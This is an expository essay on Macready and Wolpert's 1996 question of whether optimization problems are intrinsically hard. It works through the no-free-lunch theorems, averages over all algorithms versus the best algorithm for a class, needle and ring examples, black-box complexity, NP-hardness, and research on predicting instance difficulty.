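# Macready and Wolpert on what makes an optimization problem hard

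## What did Macready and Wolpert ask, and how do they model search?

Combinatorial optimization is the study of problems where the goal is to pick the best item from a finite but usually enormous collection. The standard example is the traveling salesman problem, where the items are round trips through a list of cities and the best one is the shortest. Other examples are scheduling jobs on machines and coloring the nodes of a network so that no two neighbors match. Computer programs solve some of these problems quickly and get stuck on others. People in the field often call problems "hard", but they only observe hardness when a particular program gets stuck. *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026), a paper on generating difficult test cases, starts from the point that an instance has no running time until somebody runs a solver on it.

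In *What makes an optimization problem hard?*, Macready and Wolpert (1996) asked whether some classes of combinatorial optimization problems are intrinsically harder than others, or whether one can assess difficulty only relative to a particular algorithm.

They gave two answers, which point in opposite directions. Both start from a measure of how hard one problem is for one algorithm. Average that measure over all possible algorithms and every problem comes out the same, so in that sense no problem is intrinsically harder than another. Take instead the hardness of a problem, or of a class of problems, for the algorithm that suits it best, and some classes are intrinsically harder than others. (A class of problems here is a set of problems that one algorithm must handle without any information about which of them it faces.)

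Macready and Wolpert's second answer is that problems can be intrinsically hard. Their first answer doesn't really make difficulty relative to the algorithm either. Their abstract describes both quantities as algorithm-independent, and the average over algorithms happens to have the same value for every problem.

### The article and its companions

Macready and Wolpert, both physicists by training, first released the article in May 1995 as working paper 95-05-046 of the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico. The journal *Complexity* published it in 1996, in volume 1, number 5, pages 40 to 46.

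Macready and Wolpert are best known for a different paper, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997), which proved that all search algorithms of a certain broad kind perform equally well on average over all possible problems. It had over 10,000 citations according to Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*. The introduction to the 1997 paper describes two approaches. One can fix the algorithms and let the problem vary over all problems, or fix a problem and let the algorithm vary over all algorithms. The 1997 paper mostly takes the first approach and refers readers to the 1996 article for more on the second.

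Macready and Wolpert point out that the second approach, which considers one fixed problem and all algorithms, gives results that hold whichever problems tend to arise in practice. Nobody can therefore dismiss these results by saying that real problems are special. The drawback is that the approach treats every algorithm alike, including a great many that no sensible person would write.

The abstract does not give the formula for hardness. The survey *Measuring instance difficulty for combinatorial optimization problems* (Smith-Miles and Lopes, 2012) describes what is very probably this measure, the fraction of all candidate solutions that are better than the best one the algorithm found. Wolpert instead mentions comparing two problems by how many algorithms beat random search on each. These descriptions need not conflict, since the first concerns a single algorithm's result on a problem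 rather than the results of all algorithms, but neither is detailed enough to establish the exact definition.

The model of search is better documented. Wolpert and Macready set it out in full in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, a report of February 1995, then at greater length in *The Mathematics of Search*, and again in the 1997 paper. *What Makes an Optimization Problem Hard?* cites the February report, and Wolpert and Macready present one section of the 1997 paper as an introduction to the article's point of view. It is therefore fairly safe to read the article through this model, though doing so is a reconstruction.

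### Search as a sequence of evaluations

Macready and Wolpert start with a finite set $X$ of candidate solutions and a finite set $Y$ of possible costs. An optimization problem is a function $f$, also called the cost function, that gives each candidate in $X$ a cost in $Y$. The aim is to find a candidate with a low cost. Requiring the sets to be finite loses little generality, because a digital computer stores each number in a limited number of bits, typically 32 or 64.

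Each of the $|X|$ candidates can have any of $|Y|$ costs, so there are $|Y|^{|X|}$ possible problems. This number is also finite, but it grows quickly as candidates are added. Twenty yes-or-no decisions make about a million candidates, and with only two possible costs, there are two to the power of about a million different problems.

Each evaluation in a search finds the cost of one new candidate. After $m$ evaluations, the searcher has a sample $d_m$, which lists the $m$ candidates in the order they were evaluated, with their costs. The list of costs alone is $d_m^y$. A search algorithm $a$ is a rule that takes any sample, including the empty one, and returns a candidate not in it.

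In this model, an algorithm is just a very large but finite lookup table with one entry for each possible sample. The definition covers simulated annealing, which takes its rule from the physics of cooling matter, and genetic algorithms, which produce new candidates from good earlier ones.

Real search programs often return to candidates they have already tried. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations, so they treat a program that revisits candidates as the same program with the repeats removed. If every evaluation counted, a random guesser would beat a hill-climber on average over all cost functions, merely because it revisits candidates less often. Wolpert and Macready admit that counting distinct evaluations is "simply our choice", and if others prefer another basis for comparison, they "wish them luck".

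A hill-descending program that inspects eight new neighbors before stepping to the one with the lowest objective value has made eight evaluations, even though it has moved only once.

For convenience, the definition makes algorithms deterministic, so the same sample always leads to the same next candidate. Macready and Wolpert show that their results also hold for algorithms that choose at random. One of these, random search, is their baseline throughout. It evaluates unseen candidates in random order and ignores the costs it finds.

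An algorithm's performance after $m$ evaluations can be measured by any function of the costs found, $\Phi(d_m^y)$. The obvious choice is the lowest cost. Often the order of the costs does not matter, and then the measure can be computed from the cost histogram, which counts how often each cost value occurs.

Macready and Wolpert's model also includes a prior over problems, $P(f)$, the probability that $f$ is the cost function the searcher faces. They justify using probabilities, even when the problem is stored on the searcher's own computer, by arguing that people behave as if they did not know which problem they had. Someone with a particular traveling salesman problem usually runs the same program they would run on any other, and so in effect treats it as a random draw from the class.

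### What the model leaves out

The largest omission from the model is the problem's description. In black-box search, the algorithm learns about the cost function only by evaluating candidates. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, gives the example that a black-box algorithm may not use the gradient, the local slope of the function. The restriction is severe for the traveling salesman problem, because a sensible solver would use the table of distances between cities.

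Branch and bound falls outside the model for a related reason. It builds a solution piece by piece, and when a partial solution's cost is already too high, it discards every way of completing it. This requires information about the costs of partial solutions, but in the model only complete candidates have costs.

The model also leaves out running time. Two rules that pick the same candidates rank equally, even if one needs a century of computation to pick its next candidate and the other needs a microsecond. "Hard" therefore has a different meaning here than in computational complexity theory, which measures the computing resources needed to solve a problem, usually in the worst case.

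The two notions can differ greatly. Suppose a cost function has twenty yes-or-no variables, and the cost is a constant plus a weight for each variable switched on and a weight for each pair switched on together. Minimizing such functions is NP-hard as the number of variables grows, meaning that nobody has an efficient general method and most experts think none exists. Yet 211 evaluations (nothing on, each variable alone, each pair) are enough to determine all the weights. Because only evaluations count, and not other computation, an algorithm built for this class can then work out the best candidate and evaluate it next. It will have evaluated 212 candidates out of about a million.

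Wolpert and Macready call their approach complementary to complexity theory and hoped to combine the two later. That description seems right, because their model, and so any result about "hardness" within it, concerns only how much one can learn about unseen candidates from the costs of seen ones.

### The first no-free-lunch theorem

Let $P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a)$ be the probability that algorithm $a$, after $m$ evaluations on the cost function $f$, has found exactly the list of costs $d_m^y$. For a deterministic algorithm this is either 0 or 1. (McDermott's restatement of the theorem labels $P$ a performance measure, but in the original it is a probability, and the performance measure $\Phi$ comes in afterwards.) The theorem is that for any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, any $m$ and any list of costs,

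$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over all possible cost functions. In words: pick any list of costs and count the problems on which an algorithm produces it. The count is the same for every algorithm.

Since performance depends only on the list of costs, average performance over all cost functions is also the same for every algorithm, whatever the measure $\Phi$. A program that always steps to the lowest-cost neighbor does no better on this average than one that always steps to the highest-cost neighbor, and neither does better than random search.

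The authors prove this by induction on $m$, but a direct count shows what is going on. Fix an algorithm and a list of costs $y_1, \ldots, y_m$. The algorithm's first candidate does not depend on $f$, so to produce the list $f$ must have cost $y_1$ there. Given that cost, the lookup table determines the second candidate, and $f$ must have cost $y_2$ there. Carry on to the end of the list. Because the algorithm never repeats itself, this pins down $f$ at exactly $m$ different candidates and leaves it free at the other $|X| - m$. So the number of cost functions that produce the list is

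$$|Y|^{|X|-m},$$

and the algorithm has dropped out.

It drops out because the sum includes every way of filling in the rest of the function. Suppose an algorithm has found only low costs so far. Among the cost functions consistent with that record, every cost in $Y$, high or low, occurs equally often at the next candidate. This is true of every unseen candidate, so the costs already seen carry no information about the unseen ones, and the algorithm can't use them to make a better choice.

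The smallest interesting case has two candidates, A and B, and two costs, 0 and 1. This gives four cost functions and two deterministic algorithms, one that evaluates A first and one that evaluates B first.

| Cost of A | Cost of B | First cost found, starting at A | First cost found, starting at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each algorithm finds a 0 on two of the four problems, as the formula requires ($2^{2-1} = 2$). Starting at A is better on the second problem, and starting at B is better on the third. The starting point makes no difference on the other two.

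This case is a bit too small to be convincing, because only one candidate is left after the first look and the algorithm has no decision to make. With a third candidate, C, the algorithm can react to what it finds. It starts at A, then goes to B if A cost 0 and to C if A cost 1. There are now eight cost functions. Two of them produce the list 0, 0, because A and B must both cost 0 while C can cost either 0 or 1. Two produce the list 1, 0, because A must cost 1 and C must cost 0 while B can cost either. The lists 0, 1 and 1, 1 also come from two functions each. An algorithm that always went from A to B would give the same four counts.

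Macready and Wolpert use the uniform sum over cost functions to compare algorithms. This doesn't require believing that all cost functions are equally likely in practice, and they say that they don't believe it. The sum doesn't suit the question in the 1996 article, because it adds together the problems whose hardness one wants to compare. Comparing them requires fixing the cost function and varying the algorithm.

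## Why are all problems equally hard when every algorithm counts equally?

Suppose we run a randomly picked algorithm on a fixed cost function $f$, with every possible lookup table equally likely. Picking a table this way is the same as filling in each entry independently, with a candidate drawn uniformly from those not yet in that entry's sample. The algorithm's first candidate is therefore a uniform draw from all of $X$. The cost of that candidate determines which entry the algorithm reads next, but every entry it could read holds a uniform draw from the remaining $|X|-1$ candidates. Later steps work the same way, because the sample keeps growing and the algorithm never reads the same entry twice. So a randomly picked algorithm goes through the candidates in a random order, just as random search does.

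The rest is counting. Suppose $N_i$ candidates have cost $i$. What fraction of all algorithms have found exactly $c_i$ candidates of each cost $i$ after $m$ evaluations? Every set of $m$ candidates is equally likely, so the answer is the number of sets with the right counts divided by the number of all sets:

$$\frac{\prod_i \binom{N_i}{c_i}}{\binom{|X|}{m}}$$

This is Theorem 4 of Wolpert and Macready's 1997 paper, and also the formula for drawing colored balls from an urn without replacement. Their own proof is more laborious. They match each set of $m$ candidates with the algorithms that evaluate exactly that set on $f$, in any order, and show that every set is matched with the same number of algorithms.

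The formula depends on the cost histogram (the $N_i$) but not on which candidate has which cost. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and two possible costs, 0 and 1. An algorithm can start at any of the three candidates, with two possible next moves after a 0 and two after a 1, so there are twelve algorithms. (Counting full lookup tables, including entries that a run never reaches, multiplies every count here by the same factor.) If only A costs 0, the four algorithms that start at A find it immediately, and half of the eight that start elsewhere go to A next, so eight of the twelve find the 0 within two evaluations. If only B costs 0, a different set of eight succeeds.

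### How rare is a good run?

For long runs in a much larger space, Theorem 4 has a simpler approximate form. Let $\alpha_i = c_i/m$ be the share of cost $i$ among the candidates evaluated, and $\beta_i = N_i/|X|$ its share in the whole problem. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the first histogram from the second is

$$D = \sum_i \alpha_i \ln \frac{\alpha_i}{\beta_i}.$$

$D$ is zero when the two histograms match and grows as they differ more. The fraction of algorithms that produce the histogram $\alpha$ is roughly $e^{-mD}$, times a factor that changes much more slowly with $m$.

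Suppose 1% of the candidates are good and an algorithm has found exactly 10 good ones in 100 evaluations, where random search would find one on average. Then $D = 0.1 \ln 10 + 0.9 \ln(0.9/0.99) \approx 0.144$, and $e^{-mD}$ is about 5 in 10 million. The more slowly changing factor is about 0.13, so about 7 in 100 million algorithms get this result. Fewer than 3 in 100 trillion find exactly 20 good candidates in 200 evaluations.

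Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, proved a related result, that only a strictly bounded proportion of search strategies can do well on a fixed problem. A strategy here is a probability distribution over the candidates. Montañez shows that any algorithm's average chance of success per evaluation equals the chance that one draw from such a distribution succeeds. Averaging over strategies gives a bound of this kind. If a fraction $p$ of the candidates are targets, strategies on average put probability $p$ on the targets, so at most a fraction $p/q$ of strategies can put $q$ or more there. If 1% of the candidates are targets, at most a tenth of strategies have at least a 10% chance of a hit. This bound is far looser than the count from Theorem 4, but it also covers algorithms that revisit candidates.

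Theorem 7 of the 1997 paper turns the same counting into a benchmark for a single run. Let $\Omega$ be the fraction of candidates that cost more than some threshold. The fraction of algorithms whose best cost after $m$ evaluations is still above the threshold is exactly the probability that random search is still above it:

$$\prod_{i=0}^{m-1} \frac{\Omega - i/|X|}{1 - i/|X|} \approx \Omega^m \quad \text{for large } |X|.$$

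After 100 evaluations in a large space, about 37% of all algorithms ($0.99^{100}$) have not found a candidate in the top 1%. With only 1,000 candidates the figure is 35%, because each bad candidate evaluated raises the share of good ones among the rest. Half of all algorithms have found a top-1% candidate after 69 evaluations. A program that took 100 evaluations to find one was therefore slower than most randomly filled lookup tables, and Wolpert and Macready call that sort of result "hardly a stirring endorsement".

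Using the benchmark requires knowing $\Omega$, which people searching a large space usually don't. Wolpert and Macready point out that costs are approximately normally distributed on many problems, and then the mean and variance are enough to calculate $\Omega$. I would be careful with this approximation for very good candidates, because they lie in the tail, where a normal curve often fits worst.

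### Scarcity still makes problems differ

None of this makes all problems equal yet. The arrangement of the costs has dropped out, but the histogram is still there, and it matters a good deal. If $n$ candidates are optimal, the average number of evaluations before a search finds one of them is

$$\frac{|X|+1}{n+1},$$

a formula that Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state for an average over cost functions. It holds equally for the average over algorithms on one cost function, because both averages amount to going through the candidates in random order. With 1,000 candidates the average wait is 500.5 evaluations if one is optimal and 91 if ten are. By this measure the first problem is more than five times as hard as the second, even though every algorithm counts equally. Montañez in fact treats the success rate of blind sampling as a measure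 of a problem's intrinsic difficulty.

Yet Macready and Wolpert (1995) found no difference between problems on this average, so their measure of hardness must correct for the histogram somehow. The abstract does not show whether the measure takes the form of Theorem 4.

Smith-Miles and Lopes describe a measure that gives the fraction of all candidates better than the best one found. If no two candidates have the same cost, its average over algorithms depends only on $|X|$ and $m$. If some candidates tie, the average can differ between problems of the same size. With 1,000 candidates and 100 evaluations, it is about 0.9% if all the costs differ. If one candidate is optimal and the other 999 share a single cost, it is 0.09%, because an algorithm that misses the optimum has only one candidate better than the best it found.

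One measure of hardness that works for every problem is an algorithm's percentile among all algorithms. This measure is a reconstruction suggested by the benchmark in Theorem 7, and Macready and Wolpert may have used a different one. The hardness of $f$ for algorithm $a$ is the share of all algorithms that do better than $a$ on $f$ after $m$ evaluations, plus half the share that do equally well (including $a$ itself).

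We can average this over all algorithms by comparing them in pairs. If $b$ does better than $a$, the comparison adds one to $a$'s tally and nothing to $b$'s. If they tie, it adds a half to each. Either way, each pair adds one in total, and each algorithm's tie with itself adds a half. The average hardness is therefore 1/2 for every $f$.

Here is how that works out with 1,000 candidates and 100 evaluations, if all the candidates that are not optimal share one cost:

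| Optimal candidates | Algorithms that find one | Their hardness | Hardness for the rest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.5 |

The argument for this equality uses nothing specific to search. It also applies to runners in a race, whose average finishing place doesn't depend on how steep the course is. If Macready and Wolpert did use percentiles, their first answer mostly reflects that choice of measure.

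Wolpert later described the article as comparing problems by how many algorithms beat random search. Taken literally, this measure does distinguish problems. In the example above, 10% of algorithms beat random search's average result on the first problem and 65% do on the second. One way to reconcile this with the abstract is to weight each win or loss by its size. The wins and losses then cancel on every problem, because the average over all algorithms equals random search's average.

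Theorem 4 is more informative than either of these corrections. It implies that a cost function that slopes smoothly down to a single optimum is as hard, averaged over all algorithms, as one with the same costs randomly shuffled among the candidates. This holds without correction for any measure of difficulty based on the costs found.

### Benign problems and past success

The average performance of all algorithms on a problem equals that of random search, so if some do better than random search, the others must on average do worse. On the smooth slope, for example, hill-descending programs do well, so the remaining algorithms do worse than random search on average. Wolpert and Macready conclude that no problem is benign for every algorithm, though the average loss may be tiny. If one in a trillion algorithms succeeds, the average loss among the rest is about a trillionth of the average gain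 among the successful ones.

Wolpert and Macready also compare two fixed problems in *The Mathematics of Search* and the 1997 paper. They write that if the algorithms in some set do better on $f_1$ than on $f_2$, then all other algorithms do better on $f_2$. This can't be true of every pair. If every candidate costs 0 in $f_1$ and 1 in $f_2$, then every algorithm gets lower costs on $f_1$. The claim needs a further condition, such as the two problems having the same cost histogram.

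Theorems 10 and 11 are about whether to stick with an algorithm that is doing well. Suppose someone runs two algorithms on the same problem for $m$ evaluations each, looks at both samples, and then continues with one of them. Wolpert and Macready use the term "choosing procedure" for the rule that decides which one. A rational procedure keeps the algorithm that has found the lower cost, and an irrational one keeps the other.

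In Theorem 10, Macready and Wolpert fix the two samples and average over all pairs of algorithms that would have produced them. The costs found from then on have the same distribution under any procedure. Theorem 11 extends this to samples that are not fixed, weighting each pair of samples by the number of pairs of algorithms that produce it.

The lookup tables explain why. The samples reveal only the entries that the two algorithms have already used. Their later moves come from other entries, and among all the algorithms consistent with the samples, those entries take every allowed value equally often. Whichever algorithm one keeps, the average continuation is random search among the unseen candidates. (Wolpert and Macready leave out any candidate that the other algorithm has already evaluated.)

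All this holds for each cost function separately, so assumptions about which problems occur in practice cannot by themselves justify the rational procedure. One also has to assume that the way a program has searched so far is some guide to how it will search next. That is usually a safe assumption about real programs, because a programmer writes one short rule that determines every entry in the table.

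Still, the assumption is hard to state exactly. Wolpert and Macready suspected, from a related result in machine learning, that the irrational procedure often outperforms the rational one even among algorithms well matched to their problems. They did not know which set of algorithms would make the rational procedure better. More than twenty years later, Wolpert wrote that nobody had formalized the corresponding assumption behind cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the learning method that best predicts held-out data.

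### The objection that most algorithms are nonsense

One objection to these averages is that they consist almost entirely of algorithms nobody would run. With only thirty candidates and two costs, the number of different ways to search has about 237 million digits, while the number of computer programs that fit in a megabyte has about 2.4 million digits. So nearly all of the algorithms are arbitrary tables with no short description, and an average dominated by them is a poor guide to the programs people use. The smooth slope is much easier than its shuffled version for hill-descending programs, even though the two are equally hard on average over all algorithms.

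The equality does not depend on arbitrary tables. Wolpert and Macready note that the no-free-lunch result still holds if one sums only over the rearrangements of a single set of costs. Running one program on every rearrangement of $f$ gives the same results as running every relabeled version of the program on $f$, where relabeling means permuting the names of the candidates. Averaging a single hill-descending program over all its relabelings therefore gives random search again. Each version follows an orderly rule, but most use the wrong candidates as neighbors.

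People who write real programs choose which solutions count as neighbors with real problems in mind, but an average over all algorithms gives that choice no more weight than any scrambled version of it.

One could instead average over a list of sensible algorithms, but whoever draws up the list will tend to call an algorithm sensible when it has worked on the problems they know. Wolpert and Macready similarly suspected that a "reasonable" test problem is often just one that suits familiar algorithms. Hardness averaged over such a list would be useful to know, but it would measure how well the problems fit the listed algorithms, and Macready and Wolpert were asking about hardness "without regard to the algorithm one uses". I think the objection to the uniform average is right about practice, where that average is a poor guide to how much trouble a problem will cause, but much weaker when the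 average is used to answer their question.

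## When is one class of problems harder than another, whatever the algorithm?

In their second answer, Macready and Wolpert judge a problem or class of problems only by the algorithm that is optimal for it, instead of averaging over algorithms. By this measure, some classes are harder than others.

Macready and Wolpert's use of "classes" matters because the quantity is nearly uninformative for a single known cost function. Whether that function is a random shuffle or a smooth slope, some lookup tables start with its best candidate and finish after one evaluation. Doerr (2018) states this as a lemma in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*. Picking out such a table requires already knowing the optimum, which leaves nothing to search for.

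Percentiles, one possible reconstruction of Macready and Wolpert's measure, can even rate an easier problem as harder. In the earlier example, the best algorithm's hardness is 0.05 with one optimal candidate and 0.33 with ten, because more algorithms tie for first place when there are ten. This is some evidence that Macready and Wolpert used a different measure. The measure that Smith-Miles and Lopes describe, the fraction of candidates better than the best one found, is zero in both cases.

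An algorithm for a class of problems has to handle every function in the class, and a first candidate that is perfect for one function may be useless for the rest. But a large class isn't necessarily hard. Doerr notes that if all its functions share an optimal candidate, one evaluation is still enough. A class is hard when the location of the optimum is uncertain and evaluations do little to reduce that uncertainty.

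### Needles and rings

Two small classes, which do not come from Macready and Wolpert, illustrate how much better the best algorithm can do than the average one. Each class has 1,000 cost functions on the same 1,000 candidates, numbered 0 to 999.

In the needle class, one candidate costs 0 and the other 999 all cost 1. Each function has its 0 in a different place. In the shifted-ring class the cost function is

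$$f(x) = (x + s) \bmod 1000,$$

where $s$ is an unknown whole number from 0 to 999. The cost goes up by one from each candidate to the next and drops back to 0 after 999, so $s$ only determines where on the ring the 0 falls.

Every function in both classes has exactly one optimal candidate. Averaged over all algorithms, each therefore takes 500.5 evaluations to solve.

The best algorithm for needles also takes 500.5 evaluations on average. A miss eliminates one candidate and gives no information about the others, so every search order does equally well. For rings, the best algorithm can start by evaluating candidate 0, whose cost is $s$. If that cost is 137, the optimum must be candidate 863, because 863 + 137 = 1000, and the algorithm evaluates it second. The first candidate is optimal one time in a thousand, so the average is 1.999 evaluations. By this measure, the needle class is about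 250 times as hard as the ring class.

A program can get this result only if it knows the formula. A program that starts anywhere on the ring and walks down the slope one candidate at a time takes 500.5 evaluations on average, even though it never makes a bad move.

The difference between the classes comes from how much an evaluation reveals. Specifying one of 1,000 equally likely positions takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$ bits. On a ring, the first cost has 1,000 equally likely values, each of which corresponds to a different position of the optimum, so one evaluation yields all 9.97 bits. On a needle function the first cost is almost certain to be 1, and on average it yields only

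$$0.001 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.001} + 0.999 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.999} \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}.$$

A complete search for a needle also yields 9.97 bits, but over about 500 evaluations.

The bits also have to concern the position of the optimum. In the class of all rearrangements of the ring's costs, the first cost again has 1,000 equally likely values, so it yields 9.97 bits about the function. But only 0.011 of those bits concern the position of the optimum, because a cost such as 137 at candidate 0 leaves the other 999 candidates equally likely to be optimal.

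| Class | Evaluations, average over all algorithms | Evaluations, best algorithm | Bits about the optimum from the first evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needles | 500.5 | 500.5 | 0.011 |
| Shifted rings | 500.5 | 1.999 | 9.97 |
| All rearrangements of a ring | 500.5 | 500.5 | 0.011 |

Every shifted ring is also one of the rearrangements. The same cost function is therefore very easy in one class and as hard as a needle in the other, depending only on what the algorithm's designer could assume.

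Plenty of classes lie between these extremes. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, studies searches for a short program that generates a given sequence, and constructs a class whose difficulty is adjustable. Each candidate has $k$ two-way choices in blocks of $\kappa$, and its score improves only when the whole of the next block is right. The best algorithm needs an average of

$$1 + \frac{k}{\kappa} \cdot \frac{2^{\kappa} - 1}{2}$$

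evaluations. With 20 choices, this is 11 evaluations if each choice is its own block, 63 with blocks of five, 1,024 with blocks of ten and about 524,000 if all 20 have to be right at once. The number of candidates is about a million throughout.

### Black-box complexity

Computer scientists have since built a theory on the idea of the best algorithm for a class. It comes from Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, a report that became a journal article in 2006. If $T(A, f)$ is the number of evaluations that algorithm $A$ makes on $f$ up to and including its first optimal candidate, the black-box complexity of a class $F$ is

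$$\inf_A \, \sup_{f \in F} \, \mathbb{E}[T(A, f)].$$

Each algorithm has a function in the class on which its expected search is longest, and the algorithm chosen is the one for which that longest search is shortest. The expectation is over the algorithm's own random moves.

For needles among $|X|$ candidates, Droste and colleagues prove that the black-box complexity is $(|X|+1)/2$, the highest value any class can have. Random search achieves it on every needle, and no algorithm does better. If the needle is placed uniformly at random, any fixed search order takes $(|X|+1)/2$ evaluations on average. A randomized algorithm is a mixture of fixed rules, so its average over all needles is no lower, and its expected number of evaluations on the worst needle is at least that average. This argument uses Yao's minimax principle, as do most lower bounds in the field.

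Their "trap" class has the same black-box complexity as the needle class, although it is much harder for the programs that people actually run. Restated in terms of cost, the candidates are strings of $n$ bits, and each string's cost is the number of zeros in it, except that one secret string has a lower cost than all the others. Following the falling costs leads to the string of all ones, which is usually not the secret string. Typical search programs get stuck there and take far longer than random search. The best algorithm ignores the slope, which is the same for every function in the class and so gives no information about the secret string.

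Other classes are far easier than they look. Suppose a candidate is an ordering of $n$ items, and its cost is the number of pairs in the wrong order relative to a secret correct ordering. Ten items have 3,628,800 orderings, but Droste and colleagues show that 11 evaluations are enough to find the correct one. Moving the first item to the end reverses its order relative to every other item and leaves all other pairs unchanged, so the change in cost reveals how many items it should come before. Ten evaluations of such rotations determine every item's place, and the eleventh evaluates the correct ordering.

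Black-box complexity resembles Macready and Wolpert's second quantity but differs in two ways. It measures hardness by the number of evaluations needed to reach an optimum, whereas the 1996 measure probably grades the best candidate found so far. It also judges an algorithm by its worst function in the class, while Macready and Wolpert's abstract leaves open how to combine results across a class. How results are combined can matter a great deal. For example, if we add a million functions that all have their optimum at candidate 0 to the 1,000 needle functions, the black-box complexity of the enlarged class is still 500.5, but an algorithm that starts at candidate 0 needs only about 1.5 evaluations on average over that class.

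For both quantities, the best algorithm may be one that nobody would use for anything else. Researchers have responded by restricting which algorithms they consider. Under one restriction that Doerr surveys, an algorithm may produce new bit strings only by altering a single earlier one, without favoring any position or bit value. Even a single known function can then take on the order of $n \log n$ evaluations to optimize, because an algorithm with the optimum built in must still reach it by permitted steps.

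### What NP-hardness measures

Someone who can work out the answers from what they already know doesn't need any evaluations. For example, a traveling salesman with a full table of distances can in principle compute the length of every round trip and pick the shortest. With 30 cities there are about $4 \times 10^{30}$ trips, far too many to check, but much better methods exist. The difficulty is entirely computational, because the table already determines the answer.

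NP-hardness describes this second kind of difficulty. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Efficient" means that the number of computing steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem's description. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use Sudoku to explain the difference between finding a solution and checking one. A puzzle can take a long time to solve, but a completed grid takes seconds to check.

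Like black-box complexity, NP-hardness applies to classes. A single instance can't be NP-hard, because some short program simply prints its solution.

A class can be hard in either sense without being hard in the other. The cost functions described earlier, with a weight for each variable and each pair, are NP-hard to minimize but need few evaluations. Droste and colleagues show the same for the maximum clique problem, which is to find the largest group of mutually linked nodes in a network. A network of 100 nodes needs at most 4,951 evaluations, one for each pair of nodes and one for the answer.

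Ordinary programs quickly find the shortest routes from one place to all others by reading the map, but the same problem can be hard for a black-box search. In the black-box version that Droste and colleagues study, each candidate is a complete tree of routes, scored by the total length of those routes. If the links of one secret tree have length 1 and all other links are infinitely long, every other tree has an infinite score, so finding the secret tree is a needle-in-a-haystack problem. In Silva's hardest class, likewise, a search that uses only scores needs about half a million evaluations for 20 choices, but a program that reads the first term of the sequence can work out each choice with a few arithmetic operations.

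The two kinds of hardness also differ in how firmly they are established. The needle result is proved without assumptions about computing, and the figure of 500.5 evaluations would stand even if P = NP. The belief that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution rests on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which was still unproved in late November 2026. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in that conjecture at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long such problems take, and raised it slightly after both companies proved a related algebraic conjecture.

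### Predicting difficulty

No efficient measure can predict in general how hard a problem is, even approximately, unless standard assumptions of complexity theory are wrong. He, Reeves, Witt and Yao (2007) proved this in *A Note on Problem Difficulty Measures in Black-Box Optimization*.

A simple construction illustrates the result. Take a logical formula with many yes-or-no variables, and add ten more variables as switches. A candidate has cost 0 if it makes the formula true and has all ten switches on, and cost 1 otherwise. If no assignment of values makes the formula true, every candidate has cost 1, so all are optimal and random search finds an optimum on its first evaluation. If some assignment does, at most one candidate in 1,024 is optimal, and random search needs about a thousand evaluations or more. A quick way to tell these two cases apart would also quickly decide whether the formula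 has a solution, which is satisfiability (SAT), the original NP-complete problem.

This leaves room for measures that work on particular kinds of problem. However, Smith-Miles and Lopes note that some measures require knowing the optima already, including a popular one, the correlation between a candidate solution's cost and its distance from the nearest optimum. Such measures can still help explain afterwards why a program did poorly.

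For SAT, the ratio of clauses to variables is a better predictor of difficulty. In random formulas with three variables per clause, difficulty peaks at about 4.26 clauses per variable, and Smith-Miles and Lopes describe the peak as independent of the algorithm. But the peak is an average over random formulas, and individual formulas can be hard for some programs and easy for others. *Hard Instances on Demand* includes two formulas that were built to be hard for three SAT solvers, but a fourth solver, march, solved them in 0.63 and 0.42 seconds. Formulas built to be hard for whichever type of solver was fastest on them were hard for march too. This is a practical version of hardness for the best algorithm, but it covers only the handful of solvers considered.

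Difficulty transfers even less well to language models. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard (2026)* compares families of formulas that differ 51-fold in difficulty for the SAT solver Glucose. Three language models, asked for a verdict on the same formulas, were not consistently less accurate on those that were harder for Glucose.

Hardness can be predicted very well in a narrow setting. Sharman and Hassini (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for Predicting and Explaining the Hardness*, labeled each of 3,287 maximum clique problems as hard if alternative algorithms failed to match the solution of a leading exact solver. A model that used only three features of each network predicted the labels with an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect, and 0.88 on the rarer label. Hardness here depends on the chosen algorithms, and computing the features requires reading the network, which a black-box algorithm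 can't do.

Predictors for black-box problems have to rely on a sample of evaluations, and recent results are less encouraging. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained a model to predict how often one search algorithm beats another when both use only the order of the costs. On new test problems, the model explained 85% of the variation in the results. The researchers then stretched the costs unevenly without changing their order, which affects neither algorithm, and the figure fell to 23%. Much of the model's apparent skill came from details that the algorithms ignore. A model trained on the ranks of the costs explained 66% both before and after the stretching.

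Moving to a different kind of problem is harder still. In *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose among eight algorithms. They used two academic benchmarks and two sets of practical problems, one of robot movements and one of drone routes. On the smallest problems, models trained on one of these four sets mostly did no better on another than a baseline that ignored the problem's features.

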